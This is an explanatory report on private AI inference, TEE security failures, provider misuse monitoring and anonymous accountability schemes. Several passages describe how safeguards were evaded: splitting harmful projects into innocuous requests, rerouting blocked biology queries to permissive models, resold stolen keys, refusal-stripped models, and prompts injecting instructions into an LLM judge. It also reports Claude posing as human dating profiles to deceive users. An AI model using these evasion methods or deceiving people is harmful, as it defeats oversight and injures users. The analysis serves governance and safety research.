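Phala did not use the protection fully. An attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE, then took over a server running in a developer mode that bypasses some of the safeguards. According to Cornelißen, the attacker could read requests sent through OpenRouter to one DeepSeek model from 21 October to 8 November. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped this. An outside developer had already warned that Phala's customer traffic was passing through software in a development mode.

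NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models inside the TEE. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode, even though the TEE was on. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced the affected credentials. The intruder had also downloaded account details for about 100 users and taken data, including chat history, from 18 agents on an older system outside the TEE.

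The certificate for NEAR AI's server was accurate, since the server was running the published program, including its flaw. Publishing the code nearly prevented the break-in. Volunteers at teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, noted in August that some control functions had no password, and in September that only one other piece of software separated those functions from the internet. But they missed the two flaws that the attacker then combined.

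In Venice's case, a researcher reported a weakness, and Miller mentions no theft. Venice passes its customers' encrypted prompts to TEEs that other companies run. Each request also contains a key for encrypting the answer, but this key travels outside the encryption. A Venice insider, or someone who broke into its servers, couldn't have read the prompts this way but could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this.

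Nobody defeated the chip's own protection in any of these cases, but researchers have done so in the laboratory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack in which a small circuit board that costs under $200 to build makes a processor treat out-of-date encrypted memory as current. On Intel's system, the researchers could read another customer's protected data and make a machine they controlled pass the attestation check as a trusted one.

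| Case | What failed | Did the chip's protection hold? | Could checking the certificate have warned the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | A server ran without its full protection | It was not fully in use | Probably |
| NEAR AI | Software inside the TEE | Yes | No, because the certificate was accurate |
| Venice | A key travelled outside the encryption | Yes | No, because the TEE was genuine |
| DDRop | The chip's memory protection | No | No, because the attacker could fake the result |

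NEAR AI fixed its flaw with a software update, but DDRop exploits the lack of a check that memory holds the latest data and not an older copy. The chip designers omitted this check so that the protection could cover the large memory of a cloud server. A full repair may therefore require new chips.

DDRop also requires someone who already controls the server's software and can briefly open the machine. Few people can do both in a large data centre with guards and cameras, but the operator in a decentralised network can do both at any time, because the machine may be in their spare room. TEEs are therefore weakest against operators, the people from whom a decentralised network most needs to protect its users. The researchers attacked Intel and AMD server chips, so their result is weak evidence about whether Darkbloom, which relies on Apple's hardware, is vulnerable.

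Miller estimates that TEE providers together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, or about 125 billion tokens a day. Phala alone received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter in the month before 11 November, and none after that date.

Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed, and Miller concludes that TEE providers are overrepresented among them relative to their share of traffic. Their share of OpenRouter's providers would be a better comparison, because break-ins are counted by company, but with only three removals even that would prove little. The incidents do show that a company that sells privacy can still fail at ordinary security.

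### OpenAI and Anthropic

Large AI companies, as well as small ones and decentralised networks, are exploring confidential inference. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published white papers on it, and on 25 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing, inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. OpenAI has not announced a price.

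OpenAI could no longer read what these customers send, but it would keep its other controls. A customer could therefore keep sensitive documents private from OpenAI while using a closed model that no independent node has.

Closed models make the attestation harder to interpret. Anyone can study NEAR AI's published code, but OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep some of its code secret. A certificate for a secret program shows that the program hasn't changed since the last check, but not what it does with a prompt. Customers would need an independent auditor to inspect the code and publish its fingerprint, and they would have to trust that auditor.

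According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic also announced a different arrangement for business customers in September and aimed to offer it widely in the autumn. It keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys, and doesn't depend on hiding prompts inside a chip. Software looks for signs of misuse and sends any warnings directly to the customer, without an Anthropic employee reading the material.

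This could work well against an employee who misuses the company's account or an outsider who has stolen a password. It would help much less if the customer itself were responsible for the misuse, because the warning would go to the customer.

### Hiding misuse, or proving that a filter ran

A TEE hides a request for help with fraud from the operator just as it hides a question about a lump. In October 2026, NEAR AI introduced versions of open models for security work with their trained refusals removed, and in November it explained why it had opened them to every account. Security teams have good reason to want such models, since a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of limited use for finding weaknesses. NEAR AI has an acceptable use policy and says it enforces limits elsewhere. But if it keeps its promise about confidential mode, neither its staff nor the model's refusals will stop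 a harmful request made in that mode.

The same hardware can also provide stronger evidence of oversight than an ordinary chatbot offers. OpenAI says that it checks ChatGPT conversations for misuse, but outsiders mostly have to trust that it does. A TEE could let them verify such checks. The operator would publish the code for a safety filter and run the filter in the proxy, after the prompt is decrypted and before it reaches the model. The filter would then be part of the program whose fingerprint appears in the certificate. A user, an auditor or a regulator could confirm, without reading any requests, that every request to that machine had to pass through the filter.

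Miller describes private inference in similar terms, as a technical guarantee that a provider follows a policy. Providers like Phala use it to show that they don't store prompts, but the policy could also be that a filter checks every prompt. On networks that check answers by re-running the model, an operator who adds a filter can appear to be cheating. Private inference would avoid this problem because the filter would be part of the approved program, and removing it would change the program's fingerprint.

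OpenAI's Private Safety Processing comes closest to this. It accompanies Private Inference in the company's package for businesses and, according to 凤凰网, lets OpenAI complete an automated safety review without its staff having access to the content. To prove to outsiders that a particular filter ran, OpenAI would also have to publish the filter or let an auditor examine it, and include the filter's fingerprint in the attestation. Publishing the filter would let people study how to get past it. An auditor who keeps the details secret would reduce this risk, but outsiders would have to trust the auditor.

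Even a proven filter may work badly, and nobody at the company could look at the conversation to correct its mistakes. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 1,090 flags, about 1,000 of them false. Users might tolerate having 1,000 harmless replies blocked, but closing 1,000 accounts or reporting 1,000 people to the police without human review would be much worse. Under a TEE, a user who wanted to appeal would probably have to hand over the conversation themselves.

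A filter that examines one request at a time would also miss misuse visible only across many requests. The protected program could keep an encrypted history for each account and search that too, but it would then have to recognise returning users, which unlinkable payment is meant to prevent.

The incidents of November 2026 are as relevant to filters as to privacy. A server left in a mode that bypasses its privacy protection might also bypass a filter, and an intruder who can run code inside a TEE could presumably switch the filter off. Providers also have little reason to offer a proven filter unless customers or governments ask for one. Some customers want an unfiltered model, and the same kind of certificate could assure them that a model has no filter.

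## What does provider monitoring catch, and what misuse happens beyond it?

Every arrangement described so far reduces what a company like OpenAI or Anthropic can see or do. How much this matters depends on what the companies catch now and how much misuse already happens out of their sight. The best public record is the case studies both companies publish, but they are selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it presents as the most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse.

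### What gave three operations away

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. The apps advertised their members as human, but Claude operated about three in four profiles. Over two weeks, it used more than 4,700 of these profiles to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Users had to buy in-app coins once they used up their quota. The studio also hired people, mainly to make the video calls that Claude couldn't.

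The conversations showed few signs of the deception. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some with users who disclosed a serious illness. The accounts were more suspicious, because most belonged to Chinese reseller networks, which Anthropic often disrupts by looking for account abuse in general. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. By then the studio had already deceived the 25,000 users. Anthropic does not say how much money they spent.

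OpenAI seems to have been quicker to catch ScopeCreep, its name for malware that someone was developing in 2025 with help from ChatGPT. In a passage quoted by CISO2CISO, a security news site, OpenAI wrote that the developer's attempt to speed up the work had "paradoxically" given it a chance to find the malware in what looked like its early stages. OpenAI banned the accounts, and partner companies took down the malicious code repository.

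Anthropic needed a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, to find a Russian-speaking Claude user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The user had been turning Russian talking points into material for a local radio station with Claude, and had also produced forged government documents. Anthropic removed the account, but the station had already been broadcasting the propaganda every day. Most of the influence operations in Anthropic's report reached far fewer people. For example, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

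Smaller mistakes exposed other operations. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account opened with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI (2025) linked another group of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work on Telegram. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind one propaganda campaign asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which described how they tried to stay hidden.

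None of these clues was a payment record. Payment data could still matter more than the case studies suggest, because the companies may prefer not to disclose how they use it. But a card can point to the wrong person, because the networks that resell Claude open thousands of accounts with fake or stolen cards.

A provider's main advantage is that it may see misuse early. Anthropic points out that an AI company may see people planning and writing propaganda, whereas a social network usually discovers it once it is circulating.

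### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The figure was 1.45 million for the second half and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier. Misuse almost certainly didn't grow that fast. The 2025 page described bans only for breaches of the usage policy, while Anthropic (2026) covers a wider range of breaches. Opening accounts in bulk also inflates the total. In one ten-day period, the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

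OpenAI tends to count operations, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a total of more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can have one member or hundreds, so this number can't be compared with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is a better guide to what people were doing. It examines 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into, which is harder. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at finding the dangerous ones. The sample includes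 only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to assess in detail, so it probably overrepresents people who left a lot of evidence.

### Why it helps to see requests together

A harmful project can consist entirely of requests that look harmless. Running a fraudulent dating app takes a chat persona, some translated advertisements, a payment page, a summary of app-store rules and a way to sort customer complaints, and honest developers ask for all of these.

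Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and in any month one account in 20 makes each of these five requests. A monitor that checked each request separately would find 500,000 accounts asking for a payment page and could do nothing useful with them. If the five requests were unrelated, only about three accounts would make all of them, since 10 million divided by 20⁵ is 3.1. But the requests are related, because an honest maker of companion apps would also need all five. The provider might therefore find a few thousand accounts, which trained reviewers can look through.

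Anthropic's cases include several projects of this kind. Someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents. Each request seemed mundane, but together they were part of a plan to get around European export controls. Weapons engineers in northern Yemen split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. After a guided rocket they test-fired apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

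Refusals have the same weakness as monitoring. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the developer broke the work into smaller pieces.

Unlinkable payment would remove some of these clues but not others. A provider that could link only the messages within one conversation could still have read the propagandists' work reports, because a single conversation was enough to expose them. It would have had much more trouble connecting the Yemeni engineers' sessions, and it couldn't have traced the dating apps to a reseller network through their accounts. To do either, it would need users to have some kind of account, though not necessarily to give their names.

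Providers already have some trouble linking related activity. One reseller put more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single Claude account, so the account's history mixed different people's work. Users also split projects across several companies. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to make pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise warns that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Each provider then has records of only part of the project, unless the companies share what they find, as Anthropic did in this case.

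### Stolen, home-run and decentralised models

"Unmonitored AI" can mean several different things, and the evidence for each is of very different quality.

| How the person reaches a model | Who could notice the misuse? | Whom do the records point to? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account or key | The provider, or the owner when the bill arrives | The owner |
| Resold access | The provider and the reseller | The reseller |
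| Self-hosted model | Nobody, until the harm appears elsewhere | Nobody, unless police find the machine |
| Decentralised network | The node and often the gateway, unless a TEE hides the prompt | A wallet address, or a gateway's customer |
| Anonymous payment to an ordinary provider | The provider, one conversation at a time | By design, nobody |

Misuse through stolen and resold access is the best documented. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks using only other people's Claude keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Some of the stolen data went into a search site on the dark web, where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement. The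 activity appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners.

There is a trade in such access. Thieves collect keys that companies accidentally left in public code, and brokers sell them to resellers, who use each key until it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. One group sold cheap access to "Claude" that was really a different model, and its software stole the buyers' Anthropic logins for resale. The trade has also included access to exposed home servers, sold without their owners' knowledge.

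All this misuse still passes through a monitored service, so it remains within reach of oversight. The provider can read the requests and cancel the key, but it is mistaken about who is responsible, and a banned customer can buy another key.

There is much less evidence on self-hosted models. In Mali, a person who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. It was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned this person, but the ban had no effect on the finished system because it runs on local models. A Chinese military researcher also used a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The researcher's targeting software included a scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan.

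Anthropic learned of both local models only because their owners also used Claude. If the Malian consultant had written the software with an open-weight model, Anthropic would have had nothing to report.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hears about attacks from the victims. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents operate hacking tools. Security professionals originally built these frameworks to test their own defences. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

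The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access, which a provider could in principle detect. The phrase "open models" also doesn't show where the models ran, which could have been at home, on a rented server or through a decentralised network.

Some of these models have probably had their refusals removed, but security testers use such models too, so their existence is weak evidence of how often people misuse them.

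None of the cases described here took place on a decentralised inference network or involved anonymous payment, but that doesn't show that these services attract no misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI report on their own products, and zkAPI only opened on 1 October, after the period that Anthropic's report covers. The networks are also so small that, even if abuse were as common on them as elsewhere, there would be very few cases to find. For now, any claim about whether these services have become a haven for criminals is mostly guesswork.

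### Would it have happened anyway?

A case of someone using AI to cause harm doesn't show that the harm wouldn't have happened without it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 targets. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently. That figure doesn't measure how much of the damage depended on Claude, because a government that wants to break into a company can pay people to do it.

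The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In October 2025, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a hacker and a Cambodian scam network, both of which had added AI to their existing work to make it more efficient.

Efficiency can still matter a great deal. The hacktivist seems to have had no staff, and Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have required many skilled people a year earlier. AI may let a lone activist attempt something that was previously impossible, even if it saves a well-funded intelligence service only some time. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

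Attack numbers should eventually show whether this is right. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC described a marked rise. The timing fits the spread of the new frameworks, but we can't tell from it how much of the rise came from the frameworks and how much from the models.

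Even if AI made an attack possible, a monitored model might have worked as well as an unmonitored one. The hacktivist, for example, managed with Claude, which is monitored. What happens to people after a provider refuses or bans them is a more useful guide to what is lost without monitoring, but the evidence on this is mixed.

In May 2026, Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform sent its requests through a zero data retention service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists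 intended harm.

A researcher working on bird flu had less success. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work so reliably on its stronger models that the researcher could use only two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have. So safeguards can reduce the help someone gets even when they don't block the person completely.

This benefit shrinks as open models improve. The best of them are now only months behind the best closed models, and both models the researcher used date from 2025. Someone in the same position today might get better help from an open-weight model if they had enough hardware or a company willing to host it. Monitoring probably makes the most difference where closed models have a clear lead, or where people like the Malian consultant choose a closed model for convenience and don't expect to be noticed.

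### Misuse that nobody counts

Misuse outside a provider's reach leaves fewer records, so published cases can't show how common it is. For example, if there were 1,000 cases on providers' platforms and 1,000 on home computers, and providers detected half of theirs while police and researchers discovered one in 50 of the rest, the records would contain 500 cases from providers and 20 from homes. Monitored services would then appear to have 25 times as much misuse.

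Victims notice some of these attacks. The NCSC describes the new hacking frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be quieter. But a company that detects an intruder in its network usually can't tell which model was used or where it was running. Fraud is even harder to trace to a model, because a message written by a model running on someone's home computer looks like one written by ChatGPT or by a person.

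Detection methods also change. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, when it described only hash-matching. Its next half-yearly page also mentioned classifiers, which can detect new images. Some of the increase to 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 may therefore come from better detection. Neither figure can include images that people generate on their own computers, because those images aren't uploaded to Anthropic.

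Critics of open models can argue that the known misuse is a small fraction of the total, and defenders can answer that the critics have no evidence for the rest. Threat reports can't settle the dispute because the disputed cases are missing from them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells monitored models and uses its biology cases to argue that providers need to retain data.

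### What monitoring costs

Monitoring also leads to bans on people who have done nothing wrong. In the first half of 2025, 1,000 of 35,000 appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded, or about 3%. A year later, nearly 11% did. The overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans in the later period, but many people who lose an account unfairly probably never appeal. If 11% of all bans in that period had been mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, but that is very likely far too high, because people who run fraudulent accounts by the thousand have little reason to appeal. The true share of mistaken bans could be almost anywhere between 0.4% and 11%.

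An investigation can intrude on legitimate work even if nobody loses an account. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

People may also avoid asking legitimate questions because they are afraid of being flagged. For example, someone might not ask ChatGPT about an extremist group their son has joined, or about the symptoms of a drug overdose. Unasked questions leave no logs, so this effect is as hard to measure as misuse on a home computer. Zaman and Garimella found so much personal information in people's chats that the effect can't be universal, but those chats came from people who did ask.

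Stored logs carry risks besides theft. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a model's training. Anthropic says a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but that this request alone doesn't oblige it to hand anything over. National security orders can require more, and Anthropic reports the number it receives only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

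A provider's logs can contain the secrets of people who never chose to use its service. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi models. One of these customers, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, sent internal code and working login details for several major firms. The engineer had no way of knowing that this material was going to Anthropic, whose investigators later found it.

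## Can abuse be punished without knowing who the user is?

A provider that doesn't know who its customers are can't report them to the police, and a customer it turns away can return with a new payment. EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s ZK API Proposal Aims to Make Ethereum the Home for AI* describes Crapis and Buterin's answer as replacing identity with stake. The user locks up one deposit (D) to pay for requests and a second, the policy stake (S), which they lose if they break the provider's rules. The proposal's examples of violations include asking for instructions to build a weapon or for help bypassing security controls.

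Anyone who has the user's secret number can claim D, but the user reveals that number only by spending a ticket twice. A provider can have S burned without any mathematical proof. If it objects to a prompt, it sends the smart contract the request's one-time tag, or nullifier, and can add a reason or a hash of the evidence. The contract then burns S by sending it to an address nobody can spend from, and the blockchain keeps a public record.

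### Why nobody gets the money

Crapis and Buterin's proposal lets a provider burn a user's stake for rule-breaking but not keep it. If they had instead asked for a larger D and let the provider take it for rule-breaking too, a provider with 1,000 customers who had each staked $50 could make $50,000 by accusing them all. Burning the stakes earns the provider nothing, and it would have to pay the blockchain fees and would probably lose the customers. A developer of 4Mica, a payment system for software agents, praised this feature in the thread below the proposal because it removes the incentive to fabricate violations.

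Burning the stake removes the direct profit, but a provider could still have other motives. The most important is probably caution, because missing a request for a weapon could bring lawsuits and bad press, while burning an innocent user's stake would lose the provider one customer at most. A dishonest provider could also answer a harmless question by demanding $20, and the user might pay to avoid having a $50 stake burned. Threats that worked would not appear in the public record of burns. On a network with its own token, burning also makes the remaining tokens scarcer, so an operator who held a fifth of them could gain up to about $10 from each $50 burned.

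Burning weakens the motive for honest enforcement too. The provider earns money from an abuser's requests and nothing from the burn, so a careless provider might never use its power.

Crapis and Buterin want outsiders to watch how often each provider burns stakes. A sudden jump would look suspicious, but the rate doesn't show whether the punished users were guilty. If two providers each burn 110 stakes per million requests, one may have punished 100 fraudsters and 10 innocent users, and the other 10 fraudsters and 100 innocent users.

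### What a $50 stake deters

The proposal doesn't set a size for the stake S or estimate how often a provider would catch forbidden requests, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose S is $50 and the provider catches 10% of forbidden requests. A user who sends one loses $5 on average (10% of $50), so the stake deters only misuse worth less than $5 to that user. If the provider also withholds the answer whenever it catches a forbidden request, the limit rises to $5.56, because the user then profits from only nine requests in ten.

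Honest users lose money when the provider wrongly flags a harmless request. If that happens to one harmless request in 10,000, a user who sends 500 has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Each user this happens to loses $50, so the average loss across all honest users is about $2.44. In Crapis and Buterin's example 500 requests cost $100, so the average loss is about 2.4% of the price, but it falls entirely on about one user in 20.

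A bigger stake deters more misuse, but it also makes each mistake more expensive.

| Policy stake, S | Total deposit with $100 of credit | Misuse deterred at 10% detection | Average loss for an honest user over 500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $150 | Worth less than $5 | $2.44 |
| $500 | $600 | Worth less than $50 | $24.39 |
| $5,000 | $5,100 | Worth less than $500 | $243.86 |

Deterring a fraud worth $10,000 would take a stake of $100,000. The person with the lump in the neck wants an answer that costs a few cents, and may be able to spare $50 for a while but probably not $5,000, even if they expect to get it back. A criminal group with savings could treat that $5,000 as a business expense. A high stake can therefore drive away honest users with little money before it deters well-funded criminals. It also leaves fewer depositors, which makes the remaining ones easier to identify.

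Heavy users face a similar problem. At the same error rate, a programmer who sends 10,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of losing the stake, compared with 10% for someone who sends a single forbidden request.

Abusers can reduce their cost per request by sending many requests at once, because they can lose S only once. The proposal's first version lets a user send requests in parallel, before the provider has reacted to any of them. If someone sends 100 forbidden requests this way, the provider will almost certainly catch at least one, but a $50 loss is only 50 cents per request. The proposal also doesn't specify that losing S ends the user's access. If the user could keep spending D, they would have no policy stake left to lose.

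Better detection would help more than a bigger stake if it didn't cause more false alarms, but stricter filters usually flag more harmless requests. Suppose a stricter filter caught half of all forbidden requests and wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. A $50 stake would then deter misuse worth up to $25, five times as much as before, but an honest user would lose an average of $19.68 over 500 requests, eight times as much as before.

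### Finding the right deposit

All these sums depend on the contract being able to find the offender's stake, and it is unclear how it would. Spending a ticket twice reveals the secret number, which identifies the deposit, but breaking the rules with an unused ticket doesn't reveal it. The provider has only the nullifier, and the system is designed so that nobody can match a nullifier to a deposit.

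Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the contract gets around this, and neither do the replies in the thread. If the contract could identify the deposit, everyone else could see whose stake had disappeared. The public record would then link a forbidden prompt to a wallet, and perhaps to a customer of an exchange.

One possible repair is to wait until the user asks for S back. The user would then have to prove, in zero knowledge, that none of their tickets was on the public list of offending tickets. The proof would have to cover every ticket they could have used, because otherwise they could leave out an offending one. It would therefore take more computation for heavier users. The contract would also have to delay withdrawals long enough for the provider to review the user's last few requests.

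zkAPI, the system that the Ethereum Foundation released in October, may not have a policy stake at all. None of the steps that Abrams describes needs a second deposit, though this doesn't rule one out elsewhere in the code.

Adding a policy stake to zkAPI would also be awkward, because the server that checks the payment doesn't see the prompts. The model provider would have to tell that server which key someone had misused. The provider could more simply cancel the key or close the account behind all the keys, but closing the account would punish every user for one person's abuse.

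### Evidence and appeals

A provider can burn a stake for a forbidden prompt only if it can read the prompt. The scheme therefore conflicts with confidential inference, unless a filter inside the TEE can report violations.

Even a provider that can read the prompt would have trouble showing the evidence to anyone else. Each request includes a hash of the message, and the zero-knowledge proof ties that hash to the nullifier. The provider therefore couldn't easily invent a prompt, and anyone who saw the real one could check that the user had sent it. But publishing the prompt could expose a name or a medical history, and could spread whatever made it dangerous. Publishing only the hash would keep the text private, though outsiders couldn't then judge whether it broke a rule.

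Anonymous users would find it at least as hard to dispute a burned stake as an unfair refund. A user could probably prove they sent the disputed request without revealing which deposit was theirs, but somebody would still have to read the prompt, and its text might identify the user.

A user who wins an appeal might also get nothing back, because a contract can't recover a stake sent to a burn address. Anthropic, by comparison, can restore a banned account. Freezing the stake for a few weeks before burning it would be fairer.

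### A language model as judge

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin suggests that "some other pre-agreed LLM" could apply the rules instead of the provider, with a smart contract to enforce them. He gives no further details, but the idea would help with some of these problems.

The provider and the user would agree on a particular model and a written set of rules before any payment. If the model were open-weight, a user could test a doubtful prompt on their own computer before sending it. The provider couldn't tighten the rules halfway through or apply them differently to people it disliked. The provider might not have to publish the prompt either, because a zero-knowledge proof could show the contract that the agreed model had judged a prompt with a certain hash to be a violation.

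Such proofs are still very slow for language models. Although a verdict can be a single word, the proof would also have to cover the model's processing of the prompt. Running the judge in a TEE would be much faster, but then everyone would have to trust the hardware.

A fixed judge would also be easier to fool. Abusers could test their prompts on it too, and a prompt could contain instructions aimed at the judge. Anyone could exploit a blind spot until both sides agreed on a replacement judge. If the judge misclassified questions about overdoses as attempts to poison someone, it would penalise every worried parent who asked one.

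Buterin wants a human and a model to agree before the model takes risky actions on his computer, in the hope that the two make different mistakes. The same rule could make burning much fairer, though a human would have to read every flagged prompt. If a human reviewer approved 90% of the model's correct accusations and 5% of its false ones, detection would fall from 10% to 9%, so a $50 stake would deter misuse worth up to $4.50. False alarms would fall to one in 200,000 requests, and an honest user's average loss over 500 requests would drop from $2.44 to about 12 cents.

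### Banning someone without a name

Websites had a similar problem long before AI chatbots. Wikipedia and other sites blocked contributions made through Tor, a relay network that hides users' internet addresses, because they couldn't ban one vandal on Tor without banning everyone who used it. *Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that lets a website block an anonymous user for any reason without learning who the user is.

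Nymble divides information about the user between two servers. The first receives the user's internet address and issues a pseudonym, but isn't told which site the user wants to visit. The second exchanges the pseudonym for a set of tickets to one site, without receiving the address. The site can't link a user's tickets to each other. If a user misbehaves, the site sends that ticket to the second server and receives a key that lets it recognise the same user's remaining tickets for a set period, such as a day, but it still can't link the user's earlier visits.

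An AI provider could use such a revocable anonymous credential to block a user after a forbidden request. If the Yemeni weapons engineers had used one, Anthropic could have blocked their next session but couldn't have linked their earlier ones. A mistaken ban would be easier to correct than a burned stake, since the provider only has to take the user off its ban list. The two servers could still identify users by pooling their records.

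The main weakness is that a banned user can return with a new identity. Returning is easy if the credential depends on an internet address, and costs another $50 if it depends on a policy stake. A personhood credential makes returning much harder, because each person can get only one. *ZK-AMS* (2026), a design for admitting anonymous members to online platforms, cites a 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues that proposed such credentials for showing that an online user is a real person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person and doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then show a different pseudonym to each service, so the services can't link their records of the holder.

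A ban can then be a strong deterrent without a large deposit. If access to good models is worth $1,000 to someone, a 10% chance of losing it permanently should deter misuse worth less than $100. The person with the lump in the neck wouldn't have to lock up any money. But a false alarm could cost an honest user the same $1,000, so appeals would matter even more than they do with a stake. People without the right documents might not get a credential at all. Others might sell or rent theirs, which would let banned users pay to regain access.

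Personhood credentials also require a choice about whether a user's requests can be linked. If a user always shows a provider the same pseudonym, the provider can connect all their requests, as it can with an ordinary account, but without knowing their name. If the pseudonym changes with every request, the provider needs something like Nymble to enforce a ban.

OONI, a project whose volunteers measure internet censorship, wanted to stop one person from posing as many volunteers while letting each volunteer upload results constantly without becoming identifiable. No existing system met its needs without significant compromises, so it worked with cryptographers to build its own credentials, including pseudonyms that depend on the volunteer's network.

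A milder option is to limit how much each anonymous user can do. Every credential holder could get 500 tickets a day, one for each message, and their software would calculate a one-time tag from their secret number, the date and the ticket number. The provider would recognise a reused ticket but couldn't tell which tickets came from the same user. The dating-app studio that used Claude sent nearly 170,000 messages a day, so under this limit it would have needed about 340 people's credentials. The limit wouldn't stop someone who needs only ten answers to plan an attack.

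One participant in Crapis and Buterin's thread thought that deposit-backed limits would suit free services best, because a spammer would have to lock up money for millions of accounts. For paid services, the limits would make large-scale abuse harder, but the provider still couldn't punish anyone for the content of a prompt.

### Opening an identity by court order

Unlike these methods, identity escrow lets the police find out who a user is. A third party holds the user's identity and releases it under agreed conditions, such as a court order. *Lacan* (2026), a design for making users of anonymous networks accountable, relies on traceable signatures, a technique that could also work for AI requests.

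A user registers with a group manager and receives a secret signing key, which the user's software uses to sign every request. The provider can check that a registered member signed a request, but cannot tell different members' signatures apart. If a court wants to know who sent a particular request, the manager can open its signature and name the signer. The manager can also release a tracing key for one member, which lets investigators recognise all that person's signatures, including old ones that the provider has kept. Investigators could have used such a key to connect the weapons engineers' separate sessions.

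The manager may not have to collect new documents, because exchanges already check their customers' identities. *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications* (2025) addresses how blockchain services could admit verified customers while protecting their privacy.

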